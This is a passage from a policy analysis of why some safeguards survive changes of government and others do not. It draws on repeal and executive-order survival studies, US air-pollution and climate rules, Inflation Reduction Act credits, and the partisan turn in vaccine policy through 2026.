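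Repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and becomes much less likely afterwards. Ragusa used these findings to predict few major repeals in the Congress of 2025–26, and gave even the Inflation Reduction Act, the Democrats' 2022 climate and energy law, a good chance of surviving. His reasoning implies that frequent changes of government should make statutes safer from formal repeal, because neither party stays out of power long enough to build up a backlog of laws it wants to repeal. But these changes also give presidents more chances to revoke each other's orders, and they reopen the Congressional Review Act's window for striking down recent regulations. Frequent turnover may therefore protect a safeguard in a statute but endanger the same safeguard in an order.

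### Executive orders outlive their reputation

Presidents have revoked earlier executive orders sparingly, even though orders are so easy to revoke that the first prediction should be most accurate for them. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* counted reversals during each new administration's first 60 days. Six presidents reversed three earlier orders or fewer in that time, and Ronald Reagan reversed the most, with 22. George W. Bush had the highest total over a whole presidency, with 64. Donald Trump revoked only 11 of Obama's orders and amended two when he took office in 2017, according to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*.

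The same manuscript found, however, that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%. Presidents can alter orders on their own, but they altered fewer when they faced a hostile or united Congress, which can hold hearings and controls budgets, or when much of the public disapproved of them.

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) was the first full statistical study of how long executive orders last, covering 1937 to 2013. Thrower argued that an order's survival depends on how it was made and on later politics, especially how far the views of the president who inherits it differ from those of the president who signed it. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she noted that orders made during conflict between president and Congress had lasted longer, and attributed this to higher quality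 and wider agreement.

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. About 75% had never been revoked. An order's average chance of being revoked during the presidential term after its issue was 11%, and a successor from the other party added about 4.5 points. That is a large relative increase, but roughly five orders in six still survived. Most revocations were made by presidents of the same party as the signer, including about 29% made by the signer.

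Many revocations only clear away outdated orders. A single Reagan order of 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and his White House called them "obsolete or inactive". When Lowande and Poznansky re-ran her analysis, they found that 65 revocations had been credited to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, the estimated effects of divided government were positive, negative or negligible depending on which other factors the model included. The most robust finding was the effect of disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one in office. This is the part of Thrower's theory closest to the question of party labels, so the corrections do little to weaken her evidence on that question.

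Lowande and Poznansky's own contribution was to separate orders by what they do. Some orders release, move, alter or set aside government property or staff, for example by selling land, declassifying documents or building something, and a later president cannot easily reverse the results. Joe Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of it are still standing. Presidents had revoked 21% of such orders, compared with 30% of the others. The effect of a hostile successor also appeared mainly among the orders that were easy to reverse, although the difference in this effect between the two groups was too uncertain to rely on.

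Most safeguards are easy to undo. An inspection regime, for example, works only if inspections continue, and a new president can stop them. But a safeguard can include steps with permanent results. Once an agency has published its inspectors' findings, no later president can make them secret again. Orders with lasting results have also become less common. They were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up about one in five since Reagan took office, so the long-run survival rate probably overstates a modern order's chance of surviving.

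An average over thousands of orders is a poor guide to the few that everyone associates with one party. Reagan's Mexico City policy barred US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden ended it again. On that record, an order with a strong party label will almost certainly be revoked when the other party takes the presidency and restored when its own party returns. Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office in January 2025, belongs with this small group more than with the 75%.

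The studies of orders also stop before Trump's second term. He had issued 292 in that term by October 22, 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*, far more than any other recent president over a similar period. It is unclear whether his successors will leave three quarters of these in place. A formal revocation may also change less than it seems to. *Presidential Exit* (2018) describes "symbolic exit", in which a president announces that a policy is over but leaves the remaining work of ending it to Congress, the agencies or a later president.

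### Close referendums and fading attention

Survival rates can't show whether passing a law made a difference, however much data we collect. A law still in force after forty years may have mattered a great deal, or the country may have been about to adopt it anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, got around this problem by tracing more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces his summary.

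The method, called regression discontinuity, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote has nearly the same support as one that wins 49.5%, and something as minor as the weather could have reversed the results. If the narrow winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing must have made the difference. Freitas-Groff found that passing raised the chance of a policy being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers.

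The second figure also means that many defeated proposals passed later. In Freitas-Groff's data, most of this catching up happened in the first few decades, and then the gap stayed nearly constant. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that land conservation campaigners also kept trying after a defeat. Places where a conservation measure had barely failed later held, on average, about half a referendum more than places where one had barely passed.

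He considered several explanations for why policies persist. People did not seem to change their minds after a policy passed, and he found no sign that policies generated their own support. Fading salience fitted best. A referendum happens when public interest is unusually high. Politicians and voters then move on, and neither supporters nor opponents of the policy reopen the issue. Consistent with this, policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or had attracted more news coverage before the campaign.

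If most policies stay in place because of inattention, a party label endangers a safeguard by keeping people interested in it, largely regardless of the arguments against it. Each election gives candidates a reason to mention the safeguard again, which reminds a new government that it could act. Freitas-Groff did not study labels, but he found that policies of the left and the right persisted to a similar degree. Political leaning alone therefore does not seem to shorten a policy's life, though continuing attention may.

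### Who comes to depend on a policy

A policy can also survive in full public view through policy feedback, in which it gives people money, skills or an identity that they then organise to protect. Social Security turned American pensioners into the country's most politically active age group, and few politicians dare to cut it. But many policies never build such a constituency, and in the 2013 article cited earlier, Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer warned that scholars had mostly studied the ones that do.

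Patashnik and Zelizer attribute some of these failures to thinly spread benefits, which win a policy few committed defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities, but Congress made 227 districts eligible without raising the budget, and nobody fought for it when it was merged into another programme. Policies that prevent harm spread their benefits even more thinly, because the people a safety rule saves from an accident never learn that it saved them. Patashnik and Zelizer think such policies can still last if they shift power between institutions or pay service providers who then want to keep the work. For a safety test, those providers would be the testers.

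Congress can also leave a reform's opponents a way to undo it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished many loopholes but kept the procedures through which lobbyists had won them, and the loopholes came back. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, by contrast, it set a date for closing the board that had protected them from competition, which removed the obvious place to lobby for a return to the old rules.

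Broad support at passage gives a law only limited protection against repeal. In 1988 Congress passed a law by large margins to give older people better cover for catastrophic medical costs. Opponents then spread the false claim that every pensioner would have to pay the top premium of $800, which applied only to the richest, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how the circumstances of a law's passage affect whether it is later amended. As Patashnik and Zelizer report the results, laws that met more opposition in the original vote were more likely to be amended, and laws passed when one party controlled both the White House and Congress were more likely to keep their original form. The second result is the opposite of Thrower's finding that orders last longer when they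 come out of conflict between the branches. The two may be compatible, because a president facing a hostile Congress has reason to write a cautious order that a successor can live with, while a law passed by a divided government is a bargain that either side may want to reopen. An amendment can also strengthen a law, so a law that has been amended has not necessarily been weakened.

Patashnik and Zelizer suspected that opposition does more damage when it follows party lines, but said that systematic data were lacking. They reasoned that a loose group of members who lose a vote may drift apart, whereas a party is a permanent organisation with a reason to keep arguing. Galvin and Thurston's *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* comes closest to a theory of party labels. It argues that people who benefit from a policy tend to become loyal to the policy and seldom to the party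 behind it. Republicans who gained insurance through the Affordable Care Act became more favourable to the law, but not necessarily to Democrats. The policies with the broadest support therefore have supporters in both parties, while a policy more closely associated with one party may be more vulnerable to cuts.

This directly challenges the theory of party brands, though it rests on a handful of cases. Both views could be true, because they concern different defenders. A brand motivates the party's politicians, who can protect a statute as long as they have the votes to block its repeal. Support that crosses party lines matters most when they lose those votes, or when the safeguard is an order, a budget or a staffing decision that they cannot stop the other party from reversing. The Affordable Care Act had both kinds of defender. Democrats voted solidly against repeal in 2017, and Galvin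 and Thurston credit the law's resilience largely to hospitals, doctors and insurers with a stake in it.

Executive action can start the same process. *Persistent unilateral action* uses a mathematical model to show how a president's order may survive after an opponent takes office if it first changes which interest groups are powerful. A group too weak to win a vote in Congress may grow strong enough under a friendly president to make the next one hesitate to reverse the order. The paper's example is the Obama Justice Department's relaxed enforcement of federal cannabis law, which the first Trump administration failed to depart from.

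### Putting the counts together

The results look less contradictory given how each study defined survival. Berry, Burden and Howell counted programmes that changed form as deaths, so they found many. Ragusa and Birkhead counted formal repeals of major laws, which are rare, and Freitas-Groff counted a policy as alive if some version of it was in force. None of these measures would reliably detect hollowing out, so the studies support the second prediction mostly as it applies to legal force.

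The studies agree more than they first appear to about the effect of hostile successors. Seat losses, a newly powerful majority and a president from the other party all raise the risk that a law, programme or order will end, usually from a low baseline. The risk is also highest in the early years. For programmes and laws, it falls after about ten years, which is longer than two presidential terms, so a new safeguard will probably face at least one hostile government before then.

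None of these data measure political coding. They cover which party held the majority, how members voted and who was president, which show how a policy was enacted and who inherited it. In such a dataset, the valve rule that the Greens passed alone would count as highly partisan, and the one that a Gold leader later mocked would count as bipartisan. A model that predicts survival from votes at enactment would wrongly expect the first rule to die and the second to survive.

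A proper test would have to measure the label separately, for instance by tracking how often news reports tie a practice to one party. It would then compare safeguards that had similar votes, costs and legal forms but different labels when power changed hands. It would also have to account for politicians' choice of which policies to label, because they pick fights over policies that impose visible costs or offend a core group of supporters, and those policies might have been at risk anyway.

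## Which environmental safeguards lasted, and which were reversed?

Comparing safeguards within one field removes some of the differences that complicate the large counts. Most US air-pollution rules come from the EPA under one statute, the Clean Air Act, and challengers usually take them to the same federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. But the rules' party labels vary widely. Few voters connect the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals or acid rain with either party, while even official documents now label limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as Democratic. When the EPA repealed most of those limits in September 2026, its fact sheet called them "another notch in the Democrats' war on America's natural resources" (EPA, 2026).

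### Ozone and refrigerants

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, could have become partisan. Ronald Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead, and other officials wanted a weaker agreement. Reagan overruled them, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0.

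By then DuPont, the largest producer, had concluded that it could sell substitutes if regulation created a market for them. The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown* notes, so staying out was expensive. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, Tom DeLay, one of their House leaders, proposed repealing the CFC ban, and a Republican colleague proposed delaying it. Neither bill passed. American production was about to end anyway, and manufacturers had already paid for the switch to substitutes.

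After the Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* estimates that HFCs cancelled about a tenth of the treaty's climate benefit. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too.

A Republican Senate passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, and Donald Trump signed it, even though cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) is climate policy. According to Harvard EELP's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, the act requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. Its main Senate sponsors were a Republican from Louisiana and a Democrat from Delaware, two states with companies that make HFC replacements. In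 September 2022 the Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. The AIM Act's title mentions manufacturing and leaves out the climate, but manufacturers did have a real interest in the act.

The act requires the EPA to issue a shrinking number of allowances to produce or import HFCs, on a schedule that Congress wrote into the statute. It also lets the agency set dates after which new equipment, such as supermarket freezers, may no longer use the worst HFCs. In May 2026 the Trump administration loosened the equipment limits. Chemnick (2026), in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*, reported that industries got five more years. The EPA justified the change by citing rising prices and projected savings of $976 million, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

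Much of the industry objected to this relief. *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court* (Slone) quotes the distributors' association calling the departure from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless". Firms that had redesigned their products on time stood to lose business to those that had not. The delay could also raise prices, since more equipment will need HFCs while the statute keeps shrinking the supply. But one manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it thought the rollback was too small, as McKenna (2026) reported in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*.

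The HFC safeguard is therefore still legally in force, but some compliance will come later than intended. Its supporters may also be starting to divide by party. The states that sued in July 2026, 18 according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), were all Democratic-led. So far, though, they are on the same side as heating and cooling contractors.

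### Trading in sulphur dioxide

Coal plants release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress set a national cap on these emissions, at roughly half their 1980 level, and gave power companies tradable allowances that each permitted one ton of emissions. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply sold their spare allowances to plants that could not. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had proposed the scheme, and large majorities of both parties voted for the law that contained it.

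The US Acid Rain Program cost less than almost anyone had forecast, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable in the Midwest. Power plants emitted nearly 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and less than one million in 2020. No president or Congress has seriously tried to abolish the programme.

The trading that made the programme famous has nearly stopped, however, because of lawsuits and stricter rules rather than party labels. George W. Bush's EPA issued a stricter rule in 2005 to get deeper cuts, but the D.C. Circuit found it unlawful in 2008. The rules that replaced it limited trading between states, because the Clean Air Act makes each state responsible for pollution that blows into its neighbours. Allowances that had cost more than $1,000 a ton in late 2005 sold for less than a dollar at the government's 2012 auction. The cap is still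 law, and compliance is excellent.

Emissions trading later acquired a party label when Democrats applied it to carbon. John McCain campaigned for president in 2008 on a cap-and-trade plan for greenhouse gases. A year later House Democrats passed a bill containing such a plan with only eight Republican votes, and opponents called it "cap and tax". Republicans who had been proud of acid rain trading stopped proposing it for other problems. The acid rain programme itself continued without a party label.

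### Carbon limits on power plants

After the bill failed in the Senate, Barack Obama turned to regulation. In October 2015 his EPA published the Clean Power Plan, which required states to cut carbon emissions from existing power plants to about 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The account here of the plan's later history relies largely on a timeline that Harvard's environmental law programme has kept up to date (Harvard EELP, 2017).

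| Administration | What happened to the limits on existing plants |
|---|---|
| Obama | The EPA published the Clean Power Plan in October 2015. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before any lower court had ruled on it. |
| Trump, first term | The EPA proposed repeal in October 2017, then repealed the plan in June 2019 and replaced it with a much weaker rule. The D.C. Circuit struck down the replacement on January 19, 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office. |
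| Biden | The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the EPA could not base a limit on moving generation from coal to cleaner sources. The EPA published new limits in May 2024, based largely on carbon capture. |
| Trump, second term | The EPA proposed repeal in June 2025 and repealed most of the 2024 standards in September 2026. |

Eleven years of federal rulemaking have not yet required an existing power plant to cut its carbon emissions. Each party attacked the other's rule and defended its own, but a regulation takes far longer to restore than an executive order. Biden did not bring back the Clean Power Plan, and his administration issued its own version more than three years into his term. When opponents asked the Supreme Court to suspend that rule, Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw no urgency, because companies did not have to start compliance work until June 2025. By then Trump was back in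 office, and because the rule had required nothing in its first year, companies had no investments in compliance to protect.

Power companies have taken both sides on carbon limits. Some asked the Supreme Court in 2021 not to hear the case that narrowed the EPA's powers, and some intervened to defend the 2024 rule. But the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported repealing the standards based on carbon capture (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). Few plants had installed the equipment, and the companies doubted it would be ready in time.

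The EPA estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards* calculated that the repeal's damage to health, as first proposed, would exceed the savings in compliance costs, even before counting climate damage. Whichever estimate is better, power companies and their customers would have paid most of the cost of complying with the standards, while the benefits would have been spread thinly, as with most safety rules.

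In 2015 the EPA also set carbon limits for newly built power plants, and those for new coal plants stayed in force throughout Trump's first term. The EPA proposed weakening them in 2018 but never finalized the change. They had the same party label as the Clean Power Plan, but hardly anyone wanted to build a coal plant. The agency has now proposed repealing all the remaining standards, which it expects to save $370 million over 20 years, about a thousandth of what it expects from the main repeal.

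### The endangerment finding

The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare, and in December 2009 it found that six of them do. This endangerment finding requires the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles, though it sets no limits itself. Similar findings support the rules for power plants and oil wells. The first Trump administration did not revoke the 2009 finding.

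The second Trump administration rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Harvard EELP, the EPA gave three reasons: the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and regulating them is costly and futile. The final rule rests mostly on arguments about legal authority. The EPA had first also proposed that the science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. A federal court later found that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership.

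If the EPA had said only that the evidence was weak, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and issued the finding again. But if the courts agree that the act does not cover these gases, later presidents will need a new law from Congress to regulate them. The EPA makes a similar argument in its proposal to repeal the last power-plant standards. An administration that expects the other party to restore a safeguard has a reason to attack the legal authority for it as well as the rule itself. Counting repeals would miss this harm from party labels.

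Health and environmental groups challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit on the day the EPA published it. A trade association for electric transport followed two days later, and 24 states in March. By early December 2026, the court had not decided this case or the separate one about power plants (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). Some of the delay comes from the challengers, most of whom asked the court in July to pause the case because the EPA had changed its futility analysis after public comment closed. Menton, a critic of the endangerment finding, considers this a pretext for stalling (2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Their objection may be sincere, but delay would also suit them because, unlike an unfinished case, a defeat in the Supreme Court would bind the next president.

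Winning a narrow reading of the EPA's authority could also cause trouble for industry. The Harvard programme points out that companies could then face lawsuits for the harm their emissions cause. Federal regulation had given them some protection from such suits.

### The Inflation Reduction Act, credit by credit

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was meant to avoid this cycle by paying people to cut emissions, through tax credits for clean energy. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Ragusa argued that it still had a good chance of surviving the Congress of 2025–26 because powerful companies stood to lose billions in subsidies, Republicans disagreed among themselves about industrial policy, and many of them represented districts that received the money. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked their speaker not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely".

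In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget law under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The law treated the main tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act very differently from one another, and it did not repeal the act as a whole.

| Credit | Under the 2022 act | After the July 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars: up to $7,500 new, $4,000 used | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on September 30, 2025 |
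| Insulation, heat pumps and other home efficiency: up to $3,200 a year | Until the end of 2032 | Ended on December 31, 2025 |
| Rooftop solar: 30% of the cost | Full credit until the end of 2032 | Ended on December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms: typically 30% of the investment, or a payment per unit of electricity | Until at least 2032 | Only for projects begun by July 4, 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
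| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage: same rates | Until at least 2032 | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants: up to $15 per megawatt-hour | Until the end of 2032 | Kept |
| Carbon capture: $85 a ton if stored, $60 if used | For projects begun by the end of 2032 | Kept, with the rate for used carbon raised to $85 |
| Clean hydrogen: up to $3 a kilogram | For projects begun by the end of 2032 | For projects begun by the end of 2027 |
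| Factory output of solar parts, wind parts and batteries | Phased out from 2030 to 2032 | Wind parts end after 2027; solar parts and batteries keep their dates |

Ragusa was formally right, because the act is still law and several of its credits are intact. He looks wrong if survival is judged by the credits for electric cars, wind and solar, which most people associated with the act and which were shortened by five to seven years. He had warned that Congress can undo a law by amending it, and the 2025 law made many of its cuts that way.

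Party labels predict fairly well which technologies lost support. Trump had campaigned against electric cars and wind turbines, while many Republicans favored nuclear power, and oil companies favored carbon capture. Wind and solar farms and new nuclear plants offer the most useful comparison because the 2022 act subsidized them all through the same two credits, with the same rates and legal form. Congress later split those credits by technology and gave developers of nuclear plants about seven more years to start building than developers of wind or solar farms.

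Who benefited from each tax credit helps explain several outcomes that party labels do not. The home insulation credit ended within six months, although insulation has hardly any party label and the credit dates from a 2005 law that George W. Bush signed. The households that claimed it were numerous but unorganised, and most claimed it only once. Solar power has a party label, but Congress kept the credit for making solar parts, which pays a small number of factories, several of them in Republican districts in states such as Georgia and Ohio. Wind and solar developers were also organised, and they won an extra year. Republican senators from Alaska and Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, negotiated that extra time and helped remove a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

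They did not save the credits themselves, though, which is the main difficulty for Ragusa's argument. Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma have more wind power than any other states, and all three vote Republican. Most of the factory investment that companies announced after the 2022 act was also in Republican districts. Yet only two House Republicans voted against the final budget law. A member who wanted to protect a local wind farm had to vote against the president's tax cuts, which the money saved on the credits helped pay for.

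Cost may explain part of the pattern, since the credits for vehicles and clean electricity were among the most expensive in the act. But Congress kept most of the factory credit, which was also expensive. Congress seems to have chosen which technologies to target based on their party labels, then decided how severely to treat them based on who benefited. The evidence doesn't fully separate these two influences, because nuclear plants and carbon capture had both a favorable party label and powerful owners.

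### Cost, substitutes and the party label

HFCs allow an unusually direct comparison of legal forms because they are covered by both the endangerment finding, as one of its six gases, and a specific statute, the AIM Act. In February 2026 the EPA stopped regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles, arguing that Congress had never authorised it to do so. Three months later, it merely delayed deadlines for HFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning, since the AIM Act names these gases and sets the size of the cuts. Kurt reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the agency carries out that act. A specific statute is better protection than a general one that an agency has to interpret. However, Congress could pass a specific statute for HFCs only because Republicans were willing to vote for it,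 so the safeguard's legal form is partly a result of its weak party label.

A strong legal basis can also protect a safeguard that one party wants to remove. Biden's EPA tightened the national limit on soot in 2024, and Trump's EPA wanted to undo the change. The D.C. Circuit upheld the tighter limit in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The court rejected the argument of industry groups and Republican-led states that the EPA had lacked the power to issue it.

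Safeguards are also more likely to last when companies have already spent money complying with them. Power companies fought the 2012 mercury limits, but by 2018 they had spent about $18 billion on compliance and asked the first Trump administration to leave the limits in place. The administration withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits themselves. In February 2026, an EPA release (2026) announced another victory over the "Democrats' War on Beautiful Clean Coal", but the agency had repealed only the amendments that Biden added in 2024. The party label on the mercury rules was as strong as the one on the carbon rules, but the equipment for meeting the older mercury limits was already running.

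The ozone and acid rain safeguards may have lasted because their party labels were weak, or low cost may explain both the weak labels and the survival. The order of events favours the second explanation. DuPont saw a market for substitutes before the Senate's unanimous vote on the Montreal Protocol, and emissions trading became partisan only when Democrats applied it to carbon, where it would have affected far more of the economy than it had with sulphur. Republicans also supported a climate measure on HFCs that American manufacturers wanted. Leaders had some influence too. Reagan could have sided with his interior secretary, and a Republican president with a different view of CFCs might have given his voters a reason to doubt the science.

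The repeal of the Clean Power Plan is the best evidence that a party label matters apart from cost. Coal plants were closing without the plan because natural gas, wind and solar were cheap, and power companies met its 2030 target in 2019. The EPA concluded that year that repealing the plan would make little difference to costs or emissions, but repealed it anyway. Low cost may keep a safeguard from acquiring a party label, but this one became cheap to meet only after both parties had spent four years fighting over it.

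## What happened to vaccine safeguards after they became partisan?

Companies that have paid to comply with an environmental rule sometimes defend it, as power companies did with the mercury limits. Vaccination has less of this protection because it depends on millions of new parents choosing it every year. For decades both parties encouraged parents to vaccinate. By 1980 every state required some vaccines for schoolchildren. Ronald Reagan signed the 1986 law that created a program to compensate people for vaccine injuries, and Bill Clinton signed the 1993 law behind Vaccines for Children, which buys vaccines for children whose families might struggle to pay. In 2016, 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said that public schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by The 19th (2025).

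### From HPV to COVID-19

The fight over requiring the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine was an early warning. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the vaccine in 2006, its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered such a requirement in February 2007. Legislators from his own party complained that he had bypassed them, religious conservatives worried that the vaccine would encourage sex, and critics of all kinds pointed out that Perry's former chief of staff was a lobbyist for Merck. The legislature overturned the order within about three months. About two dozen states considered a requirement that year, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia adopted one.

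The dispute did not yet follow party lines, since Republicans in Texas were on both sides. But it put the vaccine in the news, which Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought was what went wrong. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), he pointed out that most states had added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little trouble, even though hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted. Parents had heard about that vaccine from their doctors, whereas many first heard about the HPV vaccine from coverage of a political fight. In an experiment by Erika Franklin Fowler and Sarah Gollust, reported in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (2015), news that emphasised the political conflict reduced support for requiring the HPV vaccine.

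Although the mandates mostly failed, about 77% of American teenagers had received at least one dose of the vaccine by 2023, nearly all of them in states that did not require it. Doctors kept recommending it and insurers kept paying for it.

COVID-19 vaccines acquired a much stronger party label, even though Donald Trump's administration had paid for much of their development and the FDA authorised the first ones while he was president. Joe Biden's administration then distributed them and, in September 2021, announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or testing. The Supreme Court blocked that rule four months later. By October 2021, 90% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to KFF, a health research organisation. In early 2024, Pew found that 42% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had received that season's updated vaccine.

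Republican leaders might have been able to prevent this by endorsing the vaccine. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Sophia Pink, James Chu, James Druckman and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican politicians, an endorsement by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than those who saw the neutral material. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement were also less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated than those who saw the neutral material.

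These effects are much smaller than those Cohen found with invented welfare programmes, probably because by 2021 people had already heard a great deal about the vaccine. The experiment also measured only intentions, whereas a later trial measured vaccinations. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Bradley Larsen, Timothy Ryan, Steven Greene and colleagues (2023) spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in which Trump recommended the vaccine. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations across 1,014 counties. That is less than a dollar per vaccination, but only about 100 vaccinations per county. Trump's influence also had limits in person, and part of the crowd booed when he recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021.

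### Distrust of vaccines and dislike of requirements

The party gap spread beyond COVID-19 vaccines. How far it spread depends on whether the survey question is about requiring a vaccine or about the vaccine itself.

| Survey | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2016 | Should public schools require the MMR vaccine? | 83% | 79% |
| Pew, 2023 | Same | 85% | 57% |
| Pew, 2025 | Same | 86% | 52% |
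| KFF, January 2026 | Confident that hepatitis B vaccines are safe? | 85% | 61% |
| KFF, January 2026 | Confident that flu vaccines are safe? | 82% | 52% |
| KFF, January 2026 | Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe? | 79% | 28% |

Republican support for the MMR requirement was still 79% in 2019, so most of the fall happened during the pandemic. Democratic support hardly changed. Other surveys show higher Republican support, though it still trails Democratic support. A Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation poll, covered in Truthout's *Majority of Americans Support Childhood Vaccination Despite RFK Policy Shifts*, put support for school requirements at 90% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. KFF's *Most Parents Nationally and in Florida Want Schools to Require Vaccines* reports that three quarters of Republican parents supported the requirements in a survey that mentioned medical or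 religious exceptions. People who dislike compulsion may be more comfortable with a rule that allows exceptions.

Many Republicans trust long-standing childhood vaccines but oppose mandating them. Axios obtained a poll that Senate Republicans commissioned after Florida announced that it would end its vaccine mandates (*Surge in vaccine skepticism splits Republicans ahead of 2026*, 2025). Half of Republicans at least somewhat supported Florida's move, but 60% agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines "far outweigh any risks". In KFF's 2025 survey, large majorities of parents in both parties said that the MMR and polio vaccines were safe for children and important for them to get. The fight over mandates therefore probably spread further from COVID-19 to other vaccines than doubts about safety did.

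Some distrust of the vaccines themselves also spread beyond COVID-19. The partisan gaps in KFF's January 2026 survey were 51 points for COVID-19, 30 for flu and 24 for hepatitis B. Flu vaccines, like COVID-19 vaccines, are seasonal and familiar to adults, so distrust could easily carry over. But KFF ran the survey about two weeks after federal officials had stopped recommending all three vaccines for every child. Some Republicans may have been following the new advice from an administration they supported, in which case this part of the gap had less to do with the pandemic.

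### How one committee's votes reach insurers, clinics and schools

Those officials could change so much at once because Congress and the states had tied other laws to the advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). Since 1964 this panel of outside experts has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should get which vaccine. The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the panel's recommendations and in the past usually did. No statute requires the CDC to publish a vaccine schedule, but the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes the main ways other laws depend on the committee's advice.

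| Safeguard | How it depends on the recommendation | What a downgrade could do |
|---|---|---|
| Private health insurance | Most plans must cover, at no charge, vaccines with an ACIP recommendation "in effect" | Removal of a recommendation can end the duty, usually from the next plan year |
| Vaccines for Children | The programme buys vaccines on a list that ACIP sets by separate votes | Nothing until ACIP votes to change that list |
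| Injury compensation | A vaccine must have a CDC recommendation for routine use in children or pregnant women | It is legally unclear whether a vaccine recommended only after individual discussion still qualifies |
| State law | Many states refer to ACIP or the CDC in rules on school entry or on what pharmacists may give | The effect varies by state, and some states have changed their laws to avoid it |

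This arrangement spared legislators from voting on every new vaccine and prevented insurers from refusing to pay for one that the experts recommended. But the statutes that tie coverage to ACIP's recommendations contain few rules about who sits on the committee, which exists under the health secretary's general power to appoint advisory committees. The secretary can therefore replace its members in a day and influence which vaccines insurers must cover, even though repealing the insurers' duty would take an act of Congress.

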